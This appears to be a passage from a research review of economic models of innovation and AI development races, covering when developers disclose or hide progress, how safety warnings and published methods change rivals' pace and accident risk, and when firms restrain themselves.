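Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study a similar shortcut. In their model, two firms can each build a product with an existing technology, or first research a new one that would let them finish faster. Suppose the existing technology takes five years on average, while the new one takes three years to discover and one year to use. Both firms start with research because that route takes four years in total instead of five.

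Now suppose that one firm discovers the new technology and its rival finds out. The leader will finish in about a year on average. If the rival continues its research, it has a 12.5 percent chance of winning, because it must make the discovery before the leader finishes and then win an even race. If it switches to the old technology, its chance is about 17 percent. The rival therefore switches to the old technology, even though the new one is better.

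The rival could not have reacted to the discovery if it had stayed secret. Kim and Poggi do not consider safety, but if the older method were more dangerous, disclosing the lead would have increased the danger.

They also find that firms hide discoveries when the prize is very large and the law strongly protects firms that were using a technology before someone else patented it. A patent would let the discoverer sell licences, but it would also lead the rival to change its plans, which would put the rival in a better position to bargain over the price of a licence.

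An announcement can also encourage a rival by showing that success is possible. In Angenendt and Ganglmair's *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (2025), a leader can announce a patent application without giving technical details. If the follower is working on something very different, it learns little about its own chances, and the risk of infringing the leader's patent may deter it. If the two projects are similar, the leader's success makes the follower more optimistic about its own. Angenendt and Ganglmair found supporting evidence in the press releases of American firms, which announced patent applications more often in industries where firms' products were less alike.

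Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study the same tension for milestones. Reaching a milestone shows that a goal is feasible, which encourages rivals, but also that the firm has widened its lead, which discourages them. According to Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), Shao, Wu and Zhang show that firms disclose a milestone when the discouraging effect is stronger.

*Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) used data on individual clinical trials to study how drug developers responded when competitors reported early success. Developers invested less in a field after a strong competitor reported success, but more after a weak one did. This fits the idea that a lead discourages rivals only if they doubt they can catch up.

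### Secret progress and the fear of being too late

Kocourek's firms must finish both steps before they can claim the prize. In other races, a developer can stop at any time and release what it has. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, model two firms that improve an innovation in secret, through random steps of varying size. Either firm can end the race by patenting its current version. A firm that waits may develop a better version, but its rival might patent first.

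Each firm stops improving its innovation once it is good enough, and it lowers that standard the longer its rival stays silent. At the start, the rival has probably made little progress, so a firm risks little by waiting. Later, a rival that is still silent has probably improved its innovation many times, and its next improvement may be enough to end the race.

When progress is public, this fear affects firms immediately. If a firm sees its rival getting close, it patents earlier, which gives the rival a reason to patent earlier still. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's conditions, a public race ends by the time the two firms' average progress reaches a certain level. In a secret race, the progress that firms require before patenting falls to that level only after a very long time, so public races are shorter on average.

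Hopenhayn and Squintani study how quickly inventions reach the public, so they describe secrecy as slowing disclosure. For a dangerous technology, that delay might be useful. If developers spent it on testing, making their progress public would shorten the tests. The model does not imply that they would, and a firm that used the time only to make its product more powerful could add to the danger.

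### What silence reveals

A rival can learn from silence by considering which developers would have stayed quiet. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov did this in 1942, when he noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission.

A rival's interpretation of silence depends on what it expects a successful developer to do. In Kocourek's model, if firms reveal every first breakthrough at once, a silent firm has not made one. If they never reveal, a rival learns much less from silence. Its estimate of the chance that the silent firm has a breakthrough rises over time but levels off, because a firm that made its first breakthrough long ago would probably have won by now. At a difficulty of 0.1, the estimate levels off at about 52 percent.

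Very different kinds of developer can also choose silence. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill (2004) models a leader that has finished the first stage of its research and must decide whether to continue. Publishing shows that the leader is committed, since a firm about to quit would gain nothing from it. Gill suggests that Boeing may have had this motive when it announced its 7E7 airliner in 2002, about six years before it was due to enter service.

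For example, suppose finishing the project costs 40 percent of the value of the best possible innovation, and competition cuts each firm's revenue to 60 percent of what it would earn alone. A follower that expects the leader to quit will always continue. If it is sure the leader will continue, it quits whenever its own first-stage results fall in the bottom third. This example ignores any help the follower gets from reading the leader's results.

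Gill finds that when competition is weak and costs are moderate, leaders with poor results say nothing because they are quitting, while leaders with good results publish them to scare off the follower. Leaders with very good results may also say nothing, because publishing would help the follower too much. A silent leader could therefore be either failing or far ahead.

When competition is strong, silence can discourage a follower as effectively as any announcement. The follower would suffer badly from competing with the leader, and it knows that this gives even a leader with poor results a reason to continue. It therefore assumes that a silent leader is still in the race, so the leader gains nothing from publishing.

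Competition seems to make developers disclose less. Kao (2025) found that drug firms became 13 percent less likely to report clinical trial results after regulators approved a competitor's drug. Outsiders may therefore learn as much about competition as about the drug from missing results.

### A warning that also reveals progress

Ding studies disclosures whose main purpose is to warn of danger. The motivating example is Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. A warning like this helps defenders fix the flaws, but it also suggests to competitors that the developer has made progress.

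In the model, a laboratory tests its technology and may find proof of a dangerous capability. It then decides whether to publish a warning. If it publishes one, defenders take protective measures, such as repairing software. A rival sees whether there was a warning, and either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up its next round of research, which Ding calls "pursuit".

The warning proves only that the danger is real. It contains no test scores or technical instructions, so the rival has to guess how advanced the laboratory is. In Ding's example, which uses invented numbers, one laboratory in five finds proof of danger. Of those laboratories, 70 percent are advanced, compared with 10 percent of the rest. "Advanced" here means that a laboratory has reached an important milestone but a rival could still catch up.

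Pursuit adds 10 to the rival's payoff if the laboratory is advanced, because there is then a contested market to win, and 0 if it is not. It also subtracts 3, or 6 if the danger is real, because rushing is then more likely to cause an accident that would hurt the rival too.

With no news, pursuit would lose the rival 1.4 on average, so it keeps to its schedule. After a warning, pursuit costs 6 in total and pays off only if the laboratory is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. In general, this break-even probability is:

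u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L)

Here v_H is the value of pursuit when the laboratory is advanced, v_L is the value when it is not, c is the ordinary cost of pursuit, and h is the extra cost when the danger is real.

Ding proves that warnings sometimes trigger pursuit if q, the share of advanced laboratories among those with a finding, is greater than u, and never otherwise. In the example, q is 0.7 and u is 0.6, so some warnings cause the rival to speed up, even though every warning confirms that speeding up is dangerous.

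### Why advanced laboratories warn less

Pursuit lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3, because the laboratory has a valuable lead to lose, but lowers any other laboratory's payoff by only 1. Warning also takes effort, such as having outsiders check the evidence and removing sensitive details. This effort lowers the payoff by an amount equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. In return, the laboratory gains b, which includes both the benefit of a lower accident risk and any outside reward.

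Suppose b is 4. If the rival never responded to warnings, every laboratory with a finding would publish when its costs were below 4, which happens a third of the time. The rival would then conclude that a laboratory that warned was 70 percent likely to be advanced, and the rival would speed up.

If the rival always responded, advanced laboratories would warn only when their costs were below 1, and other laboratories would warn only when theirs were below 3. Advanced laboratories would then issue only 44 percent of warnings, so pursuit would not be worthwhile.

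The equilibrium lies between these two cases. The rival responds just often enough to keep the advanced share of warnings at 60 percent, which leaves it indifferent between speeding up and waiting. For this to happen, advanced laboratories must warn 9/14 as often as the others. If x is the chance that a warning triggers pursuit, then:

(4 − 3x) / (4 − x) = 9/14

This gives an x of about 0.61. Among laboratories with a finding, 18 percent of the advanced ones and 28 percent of the others publish a warning, and 61 percent of warnings trigger pursuit. Two laboratories may therefore have the same evidence and costs, yet only the less advanced one warns.

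The rival learns little from silence in this case. About 73 percent of laboratories that hide a finding are advanced, but the rival cannot tell them apart from the many that found nothing. When it sees no warning, it lowers its estimate of the chance that the laboratory is advanced only slightly, from 22 to 20 percent.

When the benefit of warning is small, it is also possible that no laboratory warns. Each stays silent because it expects its rival to treat any warning as a sign of great progress. Ding argues that this outcome is not very plausible, because less advanced laboratories have the most to gain from warning, and a rival that understood this would not speed up in response.

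### When warnings reduce accidents

In the example, a warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points because defenders act on it, while pursuit raises the chance by 4 points. A warning therefore lowers the overall chance of an accident if it triggers pursuit less than 75 percent of the time.

Suppose first that a laboratory benefits from issuing a warning only through a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt the laboratory. The warning helps defenders reduce that risk, but it may also increase the risk by leading others to pursue the capability. Preparing the warning takes resources, and releasing it may weaken the laboratory's competitive position. The laboratory will warn only if the protection outweighs the added danger and these other losses combined. Voluntary warnings therefore always lower the risk of an accident in this case, since the protection must be greater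 than the added danger alone.

This argument depends on the laboratory facing the same risks as everyone else. It could fail if a warning protected the laboratory's own customers while pursuit of the technology endangered other people. Outside rewards, such as government subsidies, legal protection and publicity, can also undermine it. For example, a laboratory that warns partly to advertise its technology might increase the danger.

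Ding's example shows what happens as a subsidy for warnings grows. Without any warnings, the average chance of an accident is 3.6 percent.

| Subsidy | Total benefit of warning (b) | Advanced laboratories that warn | Other laboratories that warn | Warnings that trigger pursuit | Change in the chance of an accident (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
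| 1.725 | 2.475 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 4 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 7 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

The percentages of laboratories that warn include only laboratories with a finding. The changes in risk are small because few projects lead to a warning, about 4 percent when b is 4.

A modest subsidy helps here because a laboratory ignores the harm an accident would do to others and so warns too rarely. Larger subsidies bring more warnings, but they also make pursuit more common. Once b passes 4.95, warnings raise the risk of an accident. A subsidy helps only if the laboratory itself has fairly little to lose from an accident. If it has a lot to lose, any subsidy increases the risk.

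An official who looked only at the published warnings could miss this problem. In the first three rows, every warning is accurate and 60 percent come from advanced laboratories, but the share of warnings that trigger pursuit rises from 11 to 61 percent. Ding shows that the share from advanced laboratories would rise slightly if rivals differed in their costs, but by less than one would expect from the extra reports alone.

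Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti also find that a moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, but for a different reason. In their model, firms with separate evidence about a risky project compete to invest first. Society does best when some firms share their evidence and others do not, and a moderate subsidy encourages this mix. Policies that push every firm to disclose may backfire, especially when competition is severe.

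### Confidential reports

A laboratory could instead tell defenders about a danger without telling its rivals. Ding cites a 2024 proposal by O'Brien and colleagues for institutions that would coordinate such confidential reports about advanced AI.

Ding adds a confidential channel to the model, alongside public warnings. Confidential reports reach fewer defenders, so they lower the risk of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3. This makes a confidential report worth 3.75 to the laboratory, compared with 4 for a public warning. Both cost the same to prepare.

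An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially, but it avoids a loss of 3 if a public warning would have triggered pursuit by the rival. If public warnings triggered pursuit more than 8.3 percent of the time (0.25/3), every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn publicly, and the rival would have no reason to pursue. The chance of pursuit after a public warning therefore settles at 8.3 percent, down from 61 percent.

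| | Public warnings only | Public and confidential reports |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories with a finding that report it | 18% | 31% |
| Other laboratories with a finding that report it | 28% | 33% |
| Public warnings that trigger pursuit | 61% | 8% |
| Fall in the chance of an accident (percentage points) | 0.024 | 0.159 |

Of the advanced laboratories that report, about a third use the confidential channel and the rest still warn in public. Both kinds of laboratory report more often, but most of the improvement comes from the public warnings themselves. Each public warning now lowers the chance of an accident by about 2.7 percentage points after allowing for pursuit, up from 0.6.

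The confidential channel also makes subsidies safer. If public and confidential warnings earn the same subsidy, raising it does not favor public ones. Pursuit therefore stays rare, and even a large subsidy cannot make warnings harmful on balance.

However, laboratories would use the confidential channel only if it were nearly as rewarding as a public warning, which in this example means a report must be worth at least about 2.2. A very attractive channel could draw in every report, because laboratories might expect the rival to react strongly to any public warning. With Ding's numbers, the chance of an accident would then fall by 0.125 percentage points, less than with both channels in use but five times as much as with public warnings alone.

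A rule could also require laboratories to report every finding. If the reports were public, 70 percent would come from advanced laboratories, so the rival would always speed up. With Ding's numbers, the chance of an accident would rise by 0.2 percentage points. If the same reports went only to defenders, the chance would fall by 0.4 points. Ding warns that a reporting rule might also change which tests laboratories run, and a laboratory that stopped looking for dangers would have no findings about them to report.

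### Limits of the warning model

The rival speeds up because it thinks it can still catch an advanced laboratory. If the gap were too large to close, news of the laboratory's progress would discourage the rival, as in the part of Kocourek's model where the rival stays behind. Advanced laboratories would then have an extra reason to warn the public. The effect of a public warning depends partly on the size of the gap, which outsiders may not know.

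The rival also makes only one decision, whether to speed up, and speeding up adds a fixed amount of danger. Ding's laboratory makes no further choices after its warning, unlike the leader in the safety models, so the model leaves out any danger from the laboratory itself rushing to stay ahead.

In Ding's calculations, the confidential channel never leaks. If rivals sometimes learned of confidential reports, advanced laboratories would have less reason to make them. The calculations also rule out exaggeration, because every warning comes with proof. In reality, a rival might dismiss a true warning as advertising, or speed up because of a false one.

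Real announcements often combine a warning with test scores, and may also explain how the developer found the danger or built the system. A rival could then copy the method as well as change its pace.

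## Publications that also spread methods

The comparisons of private and public information hold each racer's capability fixed. But a research paper, a released model or a detailed demonstration can also show rivals how to build something, which raises a laggard's capability and shrinks the gap.

### The belief effect and the catch-up effect

The earlier example, in which the racers have capabilities of 1.3 and 0.3, can show the two effects separately. As before, the better performer always wins, capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, and enmity is 0.9. Suppose the leader has a method that would raise the laggard's capability from 0.3 to 1.0.

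| What spreads | Laggard's capability | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0.68 | 32% |
| Both capability levels | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0% |
| The method | 1.0 | 0.68 | 32% |
| The method and both capability levels | 1.0 | 0.33 | 67% |

Publishing only the capability levels changes beliefs and, as before, lets the leader take full precautions. Publishing the method as well cuts the capability gap from 1.0 to 0.3. The laggard could now overtake by taking fewer precautions, so the leader drops two thirds of its own. The belief effect lowers the risk by 32 percentage points, and the catch-up effect then raises it by 67, for a net increase of 35.

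The third row could describe a theft that the leader never notices. The laggard becomes stronger, but the leader behaves as before and still wins. In this example, a stronger laggard adds danger only when the leader knows about it.

A less useful method would do less harm. The leader can keep full precautions as long as the laggard's capability stays at or below 0.4. Publication still makes the race safer than secrecy would if the laggard's capability ends up below about 0.68.

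When luck plays a large part, a race can become safer if the laggard catches up. The next table compares the earlier pair's race (public capabilities, a gap of 0.48 and an enmity of 1) with the same race after the laggard has caught up completely.

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance of disaster with a gap of 0.48 | Chance of disaster with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 6 | 53% | 67% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
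| 20 | 61% | 90% |
| Infinite | 52% | 100% |

When m is 2, only a competitor that is behind cuts its precautions, so the risk disappears if it catches up. At higher values of m, closing the gap makes the race more dangerous.

Routinely publishing methods would narrow many gaps at once. With public capabilities, a μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, halving every gap would raise the average risk in a certain-win race from 49 to 73 percent.

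*Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to reduce its risks. If the states are moderately adversarial, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Between highly adversarial states, however, catching up can lower the shared risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also links unsafe choices to being behind. Helping a laggard catch up may therefore lead a desperate rival to take fewer risks, but it may also give a cautious rival a reason to take more.

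### News that something works

A developer can help its rivals without publishing any method. Suppose a laboratory knows five possible routes to a milestone and gives each a 10 percent chance of working, independently of the others. Trying a route costs 15 percent of what success would be worth, so the laboratory tries none.

Then a rival announces that one of the five routes works, without saying which. Before the news, the chance that at least one route worked was 41 percent. The announcement makes that certain, which raises each route's chance of working from 10 percent to 0.10/0.41, or 24 percent. The laboratory now has a reason to move staff from other projects to this one, even though it has learned nothing about how the rival succeeded.

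In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants*, Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu (2025) tested how people respond to others' discoveries. Their 154 participants, most of them in groups of four, searched a map of hexagons for hidden treasure. About one hexagon in 20 held a treasure, and treasures lay in clusters of three. The first find in a cluster earned 320 points and the other two earned 80 each. Participants spent between 5 and 35 points on each search. Group members could see each other's finds but not their failures.

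In one condition, whoever found the first treasure had the sole right to search around it. Other players could not use the find, yet they searched significantly more often right after seeing it. This supports the idea that news of success encourages effort. It is weaker evidence that proof of feasibility does the same, because the players already knew the map contained treasure.

Publishing a working idea can also make a race more decisive, because rivals can then improve a known technology instead of searching for one. Emery-Xu and colleagues link this shift to a higher m. For the pair in the table above, closing the gap while raising m from 2 to 6 would increase the chance of disaster from 8 to 67 percent.

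### Why a developer might release its work

Developers often release methods by choice, even when rivals can use them. In Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel's *Why Open Source?* (2026), each AI team decides whether to open its model. Opening brings the team bug fixes, improvements and a better reputation among recruits, but also helps competitors. Each team cares about its position relative to its best rival, so it opens its model if doing so improves its own position more than the best rival's.

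For example, suppose the leading team is at 10 points and its rivals are at 8 and 7. Opening the model would add 1 point to the leader, 0.5 to the second team and 3 to the third. The leader would rise to 11 and the third team to 10, cutting the lead from 2 points to 1. If the leader had to choose between full release and none, it would keep the model closed.

The model also allows partial release, such as publishing a system's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without everything else needed to build it. If the benefits grow in proportion to how much the leader releases, the leader does best by releasing 40 percent. It then reaches 10.4 and each rival reaches 8.2, so its lead grows to 2.2. Any further release would help the third team more than the leader.

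Mladenovic and colleagues find that lower-ranked teams have a stronger incentive to open their models, because their work adds little to what the leaders can already do.

Under their rule, applied to one release at a time, a leader that judges the gains correctly never opens its model if doing so would shrink its lead. A follower opens its model only if this brings it closer to the leader. Voluntary releases by followers are therefore more likely to create a close race than voluntary releases by the leader. A third-ranked team also has no reason to consider whether its release helps the second-ranked team catch the first.

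A leader might publish something that narrows its lead if the outside reward for doing so is large enough. For example, Mladenovic and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements. The payoffs in their model measure only scientific progress, so they do not show whether such a release would be worth the added risk.

### How visible solutions change the pace

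In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) studied 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine fields, including superconductors, AI and Formula 1 racing. In all nine, new records came in bursts separated by long periods without progress. They explain the bursts with a model in which people sometimes try something completely new, but otherwise change one part of the best existing solution. In the model, a breakthrough makes a series of small improvements possible.

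If competitors can see the best solution, all of them can work on improving it. Yin and Wang tested this with 19 programming contests. In the earlier contests, participants could always see one another's solutions, while the later ones hid solutions for the first two days. Participants set about 2.3 times as many records when solutions were visible as in hidden phases of the same length.

The comparison within the later contests is informative because records came faster after the solutions became visible, even though records usually become harder to break over time. Some of that increase may have been a one-time burst as participants combined two days of hidden work. The figure also reflects the number of records, not their size, so it does not show that overall performance improved 2.3 times as fast.

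In data-science competitions with hidden solutions, record holders kept setting new records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's rate fell steeply. In Yin and Wang's model, the rate falls by about a third for record holders and by about 90 percent for the others between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt. Secrecy can therefore widen the leader's advantage over time, while openness keeps more competitors close to the leader.

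In the treasure experiment, players searched for follow-up treasures 90 percent of the time when anyone could use a discovery, compared with 78 percent when the finder had sole rights. But under open access they often searched the same places, and needed 8.4 searches per treasure instead of about 7. If each attempt at a dangerous technology can cause an accident, such duplication adds risk as well as expense. Lampert and colleagues had calculated that sole rights should increase searching for first treasures, but they found no significant increase.

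### Sharing technology in return for restraint

A leader can also use its methods to persuade a laggard to stop racing. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model two states that build up AI knowledge through research. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

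In each period, a state that does research spends resources, may make a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Each discovery has some chance of being a transformative AI, which ends the race and gives its owner a lasting advantage. Other discoveries bring smaller benefits.

Under the bargain, only the leader does research. Whenever it makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older piece of knowledge, so the gap stays the same. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard starts research, the deal ends and both states race. While the deal holds, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both face fewer accidents, because the laggard has stopped experimenting and receives only designs that the leader has already tested.

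The bargain depends on the size of the gap and on how valuable ordinary discoveries are:

- If they are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind either gives up by itself or accepts a deal.
- If they are worth a moderate amount, a deal may be possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large. A close laggard would rather try to win, and a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to share anything.
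- If they are worth a lot, no deal is possible at any gap.

Higher stakes can make cooperation easier, as one of Stafford and Trager's examples shows. Each period of research has a 40 percent chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being transformative. Winning is worth 1 per period and losing is worth -4. The states reach a deal only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If losing is worth -1 instead, they never reach a deal, because the leader has too little to fear from a race.

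Paying the laggard to stay out often works less well than sharing technology with it. The leader would keep pulling ahead until the laggard was no longer a threat, and could then stop paying. A laggard that expected this would start racing earlier, while it still had a chance. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep honouring the deal.

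Stafford and Trager also ask how much monitoring the bargain needs. In one version, the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, although an accident would expose it. A deal can still hold if transformative AI is probably a long way off, or if accidents are likely or costly. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one piece of knowledge on a fixed schedule. This deal can collapse by mistake, because a leader with nothing new to share looks the same to the laggard as one that is cheating.

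In each version, only one side is unable to see whether the other cheats, so neither version shows that a deal would hold if both could cheat unseen. Stafford and Trager expect real agreements to need at least some way to detect large-scale cheating. The states would also have to agree on what counts as one unit of knowledge, and the model assumes that they do.

The main historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons objected to the first American and Soviet drafts, and accepted the treaty after negotiators added promises of access to civilian nuclear technology. The superpowers took the objections seriously because several of these countries were close to building a bomb. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. Alliances and security guarantees contributed to this restraint, as well as the treaty.

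Some historians doubt that the treaty was such a bargain. Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping countries that gave up weapons, and that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Other studies cited by Stafford and Trager find that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, though one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. The shared knowledge may therefore have helped countries catch up in ways that the treaty's restrictions only partly offset.

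A developer that publishes a method for everyone gets no promise from its rivals in return. It could threaten to stop publishing, but stopping would punish cautious and reckless rivals alike.

### Safety methods and capability methods

A new safety method reduces how much performance a racer gives up for each unit of safety. If the method halves that amount for two evenly matched rivals with public information, their safety level doubles, up to the maximum. With an enmity of 0.9 and an m of 6, it rises from 0.37 to 0.74.

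The effect on unequal rivals depends on who has the technique. The table extends the race model to two pairs with public capabilities.

| Who has the safety technique | Chance of disaster when the better performer always wins (gap 0.3, enmity 0.9) | Chance of disaster when m = 10 (gap 0.48, enmity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 67% | 60% |
| Only the laggard | 68% | 57% |
| Only the leader | 25% | 22% |
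| Both | 33% | 20% |

Most of the benefit comes from the leader having the technique. When the better performer always wins, sharing it with the laggard raises the risk from 25 to 33 percent. The laggard could overtake while giving up less safety, which makes overtaking more attractive and forces the leader to cut some of its precautions. When luck plays a part, the laggard sometimes wins and its precautions matter, so sharing lowers the risk slightly. The case for sharing is stronger if the loser's system can also cause a disaster.

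Many results improve both safety and capability. For example, a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably can make it both easier to control and more useful. Suppose an outside researcher publishes a technique that halves the cost of safety for both racers but also helps the laggard catch up. If the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is proportional to the gap divided by the cost of safety. The publication therefore makes the race safer if it closes less than half the gap, and more dangerous if it closes more than half.

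*Safety Not Guaranteed* argues that states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it, which can offset or even reverse the benefit.

### Learning from a rival's deployment

Releasing a product also gives rivals information about whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can deploy an AI system immediately or spend one period testing it privately, which finds only some of the dangers. Deployment reveals whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one after the first period.

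Suppose the firms' systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 29 percent chance that they are unsafe. A firm that serves the whole market earns 1 per period if its system is safe and loses 4 if it is unsafe. A private test detects an unsafe system 65 percent of the time. A firm that deploys first keeps 60 percent of the market if its rival follows.

Under Choi and colleagues' formulas, a firm that deployed alone would lose 0.02 on average, while its rival would gain 0.28 by waiting to see what happened. Together they would gain 0.26, compared with 0.04 if both waited. But each firm wants the other to go first, so neither deploys in the first period.

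A larger advantage for the first firm reverses this. If it would keep 90 percent of the market, both firms deploy immediately. If private tests also detect 90 percent of unsafe systems, the firms would earn more in total by waiting, 0.49 instead of 0.26. But each would still deploy for fear of missing out if it expected the other to deploy.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that moving first may bring little advantage in AI, and cites research finding that late movers often do better. If so, firms have less reason to cut back on safety to move faster.

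Published methods can make rivals' systems more alike. Firms then learn more from a rival's failure, but their own systems are also more likely to have the same flaw. Choi and colleagues find that greater similarity makes it more likely that both firms will deploy too early.

Firms could also learn from each other by sharing test results, without exposing the public to an untested system. Choi and colleagues assume that these results stay private. If the two firms in the first example shared them, and their tests were independent, at least one test would detect an unsafe system 88 percent of the time. The chance that an unsafe system reached the market would fall from 17 percent to 4 percent. Waiting would then be worth 0.57 to the firms together, more than twice what they could gain from a trial on the public.

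## Hidden progress and mutual restraint over time

In most of the models so far, each racer chooses its precautions once, and the race ends before anyone can react. Real developers can watch a rival for months or years and change their plans when it speeds up. News of a rival's progress then shows whether the rival is holding back, as well as who is ahead. A racer that expects to hear soon after a rival stops holding back can also threaten to respond.

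### Deploying now or learning more

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that learn about a dangerous technology over time. Knowledge has three levels, and a state at the top level can use the technology without risk. In every period, each state sees both states' levels and decides whether to deploy the technology or wait and learn more.

A state at the middle level can deploy a powerful version, or a weaker one that it understands better and can use more safely. A state at the bottom level has only the weaker version and does not yet understand it well. A deployment may win the race, cause a disaster that harms both states, or achieve nothing, in which case the race continues.

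Suppose that deploying the weaker version ends the race 14 percent of the time. For a state at the middle level, 13 points of this are victory and 1 point is disaster. For a state at the bottom level, only 3 points are victory and 11 are disaster. Each state has a 1 percent chance of moving up a level in each period, and the powerful version is too dangerous for either to use. Solving the model with these numbers gives the following risks over the whole race:

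| Enmity | What a laggard at the bottom level does | Chance of disaster with the laggard behind | Chance of disaster once the laggard catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Waits | 7% | 7% |
| 0.95 | Deploys at once | 41% | 7% |

At an enmity of 0.95, the laggard has about a 3 percent chance of winning if it waits and an 11 percent chance if it deploys. Deploying also makes a disaster far more likely, but the laggard considers a disaster hardly worse than the defeat it expects. If it catches up, it can deploy the same version with much less danger. In this example, the laggard starts to gamble at an enmity of about 0.8.

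A laggard whose technology almost never works has no reason to gamble, however bitter the rivalry. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that still has some chance of success. The leader may become reckless too, deploying early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

In another case, with an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, a laggard can hold back, and above 20 percent the leader can too. Reducing the chance of disaster per attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore raise the overall risk, because both states would stop waiting.

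Knowledge levels are always public in this model, so it does not directly compare openness with secrecy. It also includes only strategies that depend on the states' current positions, so a state can respond when its rival catches up but cannot punish the rival for breaking a promise.

### Racing and pacing

In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies publicly backed a slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assesses the proposal. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when two firms would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them to.

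At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. Its capability, which was fixed in the earlier models, now grows at that speed. A safety threshold marks how much capability current safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

No disaster can strike while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at a rate λ (lambda), called the hazard, and would permanently end both firms' profits. At a hazard of 0.6, for example, the chance of a disaster in the next 0.01 units of time is about 0.6 percent. The hazard can grow as the more capable firm moves further above the threshold, but it is constant in the examples here.

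A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms profit when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r.

Two firms that start level on the threshold can pace, which means that both advance at speed g and stay safe. They can also race, which makes their profits grow faster but exposes them to the hazard. For each unit of a firm's current profit, its expected future profits are worth:

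- 1/[r − g(α − β)] if both pace forever
- 1/[r − (α − β) + λ] if both race forever
- 1/[r − α + gβ + λ] if it races and its rival keeps pacing forever

If α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, pacing is worth 1/2.5, or 0.4, regardless of the hazard.

| Hazard (λ) | Both pace | Both race | One races while its rival keeps pacing | Possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.526 | Racing only |
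| 0.6 | 0.400 | 0.385 | 0.476 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.417 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | 0.370 | Pacing only |

When the hazard is below 0.5, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so a threat to race does not deter either firm, and they do not pace permanently in any equilibrium. The general formula for this cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth that the firms get from racing together.

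Between 0.5 and 1, both firms would rather both pace than both race, but each would gain most by racing while its rival paced. Restraint therefore requires a threat. For example, both firms can pace until one of them races, then race forever. The threat is credible because a firm does best to race if its rival will race. For the same reason, two firms that expect each other to race will do so, even though both would be better off pacing.

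A firm would not want to race, even if its rival never responded, when the hazard is above 1, which is the extra profit growth from racing alone, (1 − g)α. Above this cutoff, a leading firm would also rather slow down for a while than keep racing, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium if progress is public.

In the middle range, a firm with a small lead chooses whether to race or slow down based on what it expects its rival to do once they are level. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the leader is exactly on the safety threshold, with a rival 0.1 units behind. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down is worth 0.370 if the rival starts pacing after it catches up, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing.

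Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because firms give up less speed by staying on the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. This would rule out permanent racing at a hazard of 0.45, where racing was previously the only outcome.

Restraint gets harder the longer firms delay it. If equally advanced firms have already moved above the threshold, they can return to safety only by pausing until the threshold catches up. During the pause, they remain in danger and their profits stop growing. At a hazard of 0.9, firms following the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* pause only if they are no more than about 0.06 units above the threshold. At full speed, they would pass that point after 0.12 units of time, and from then on they keep racing.

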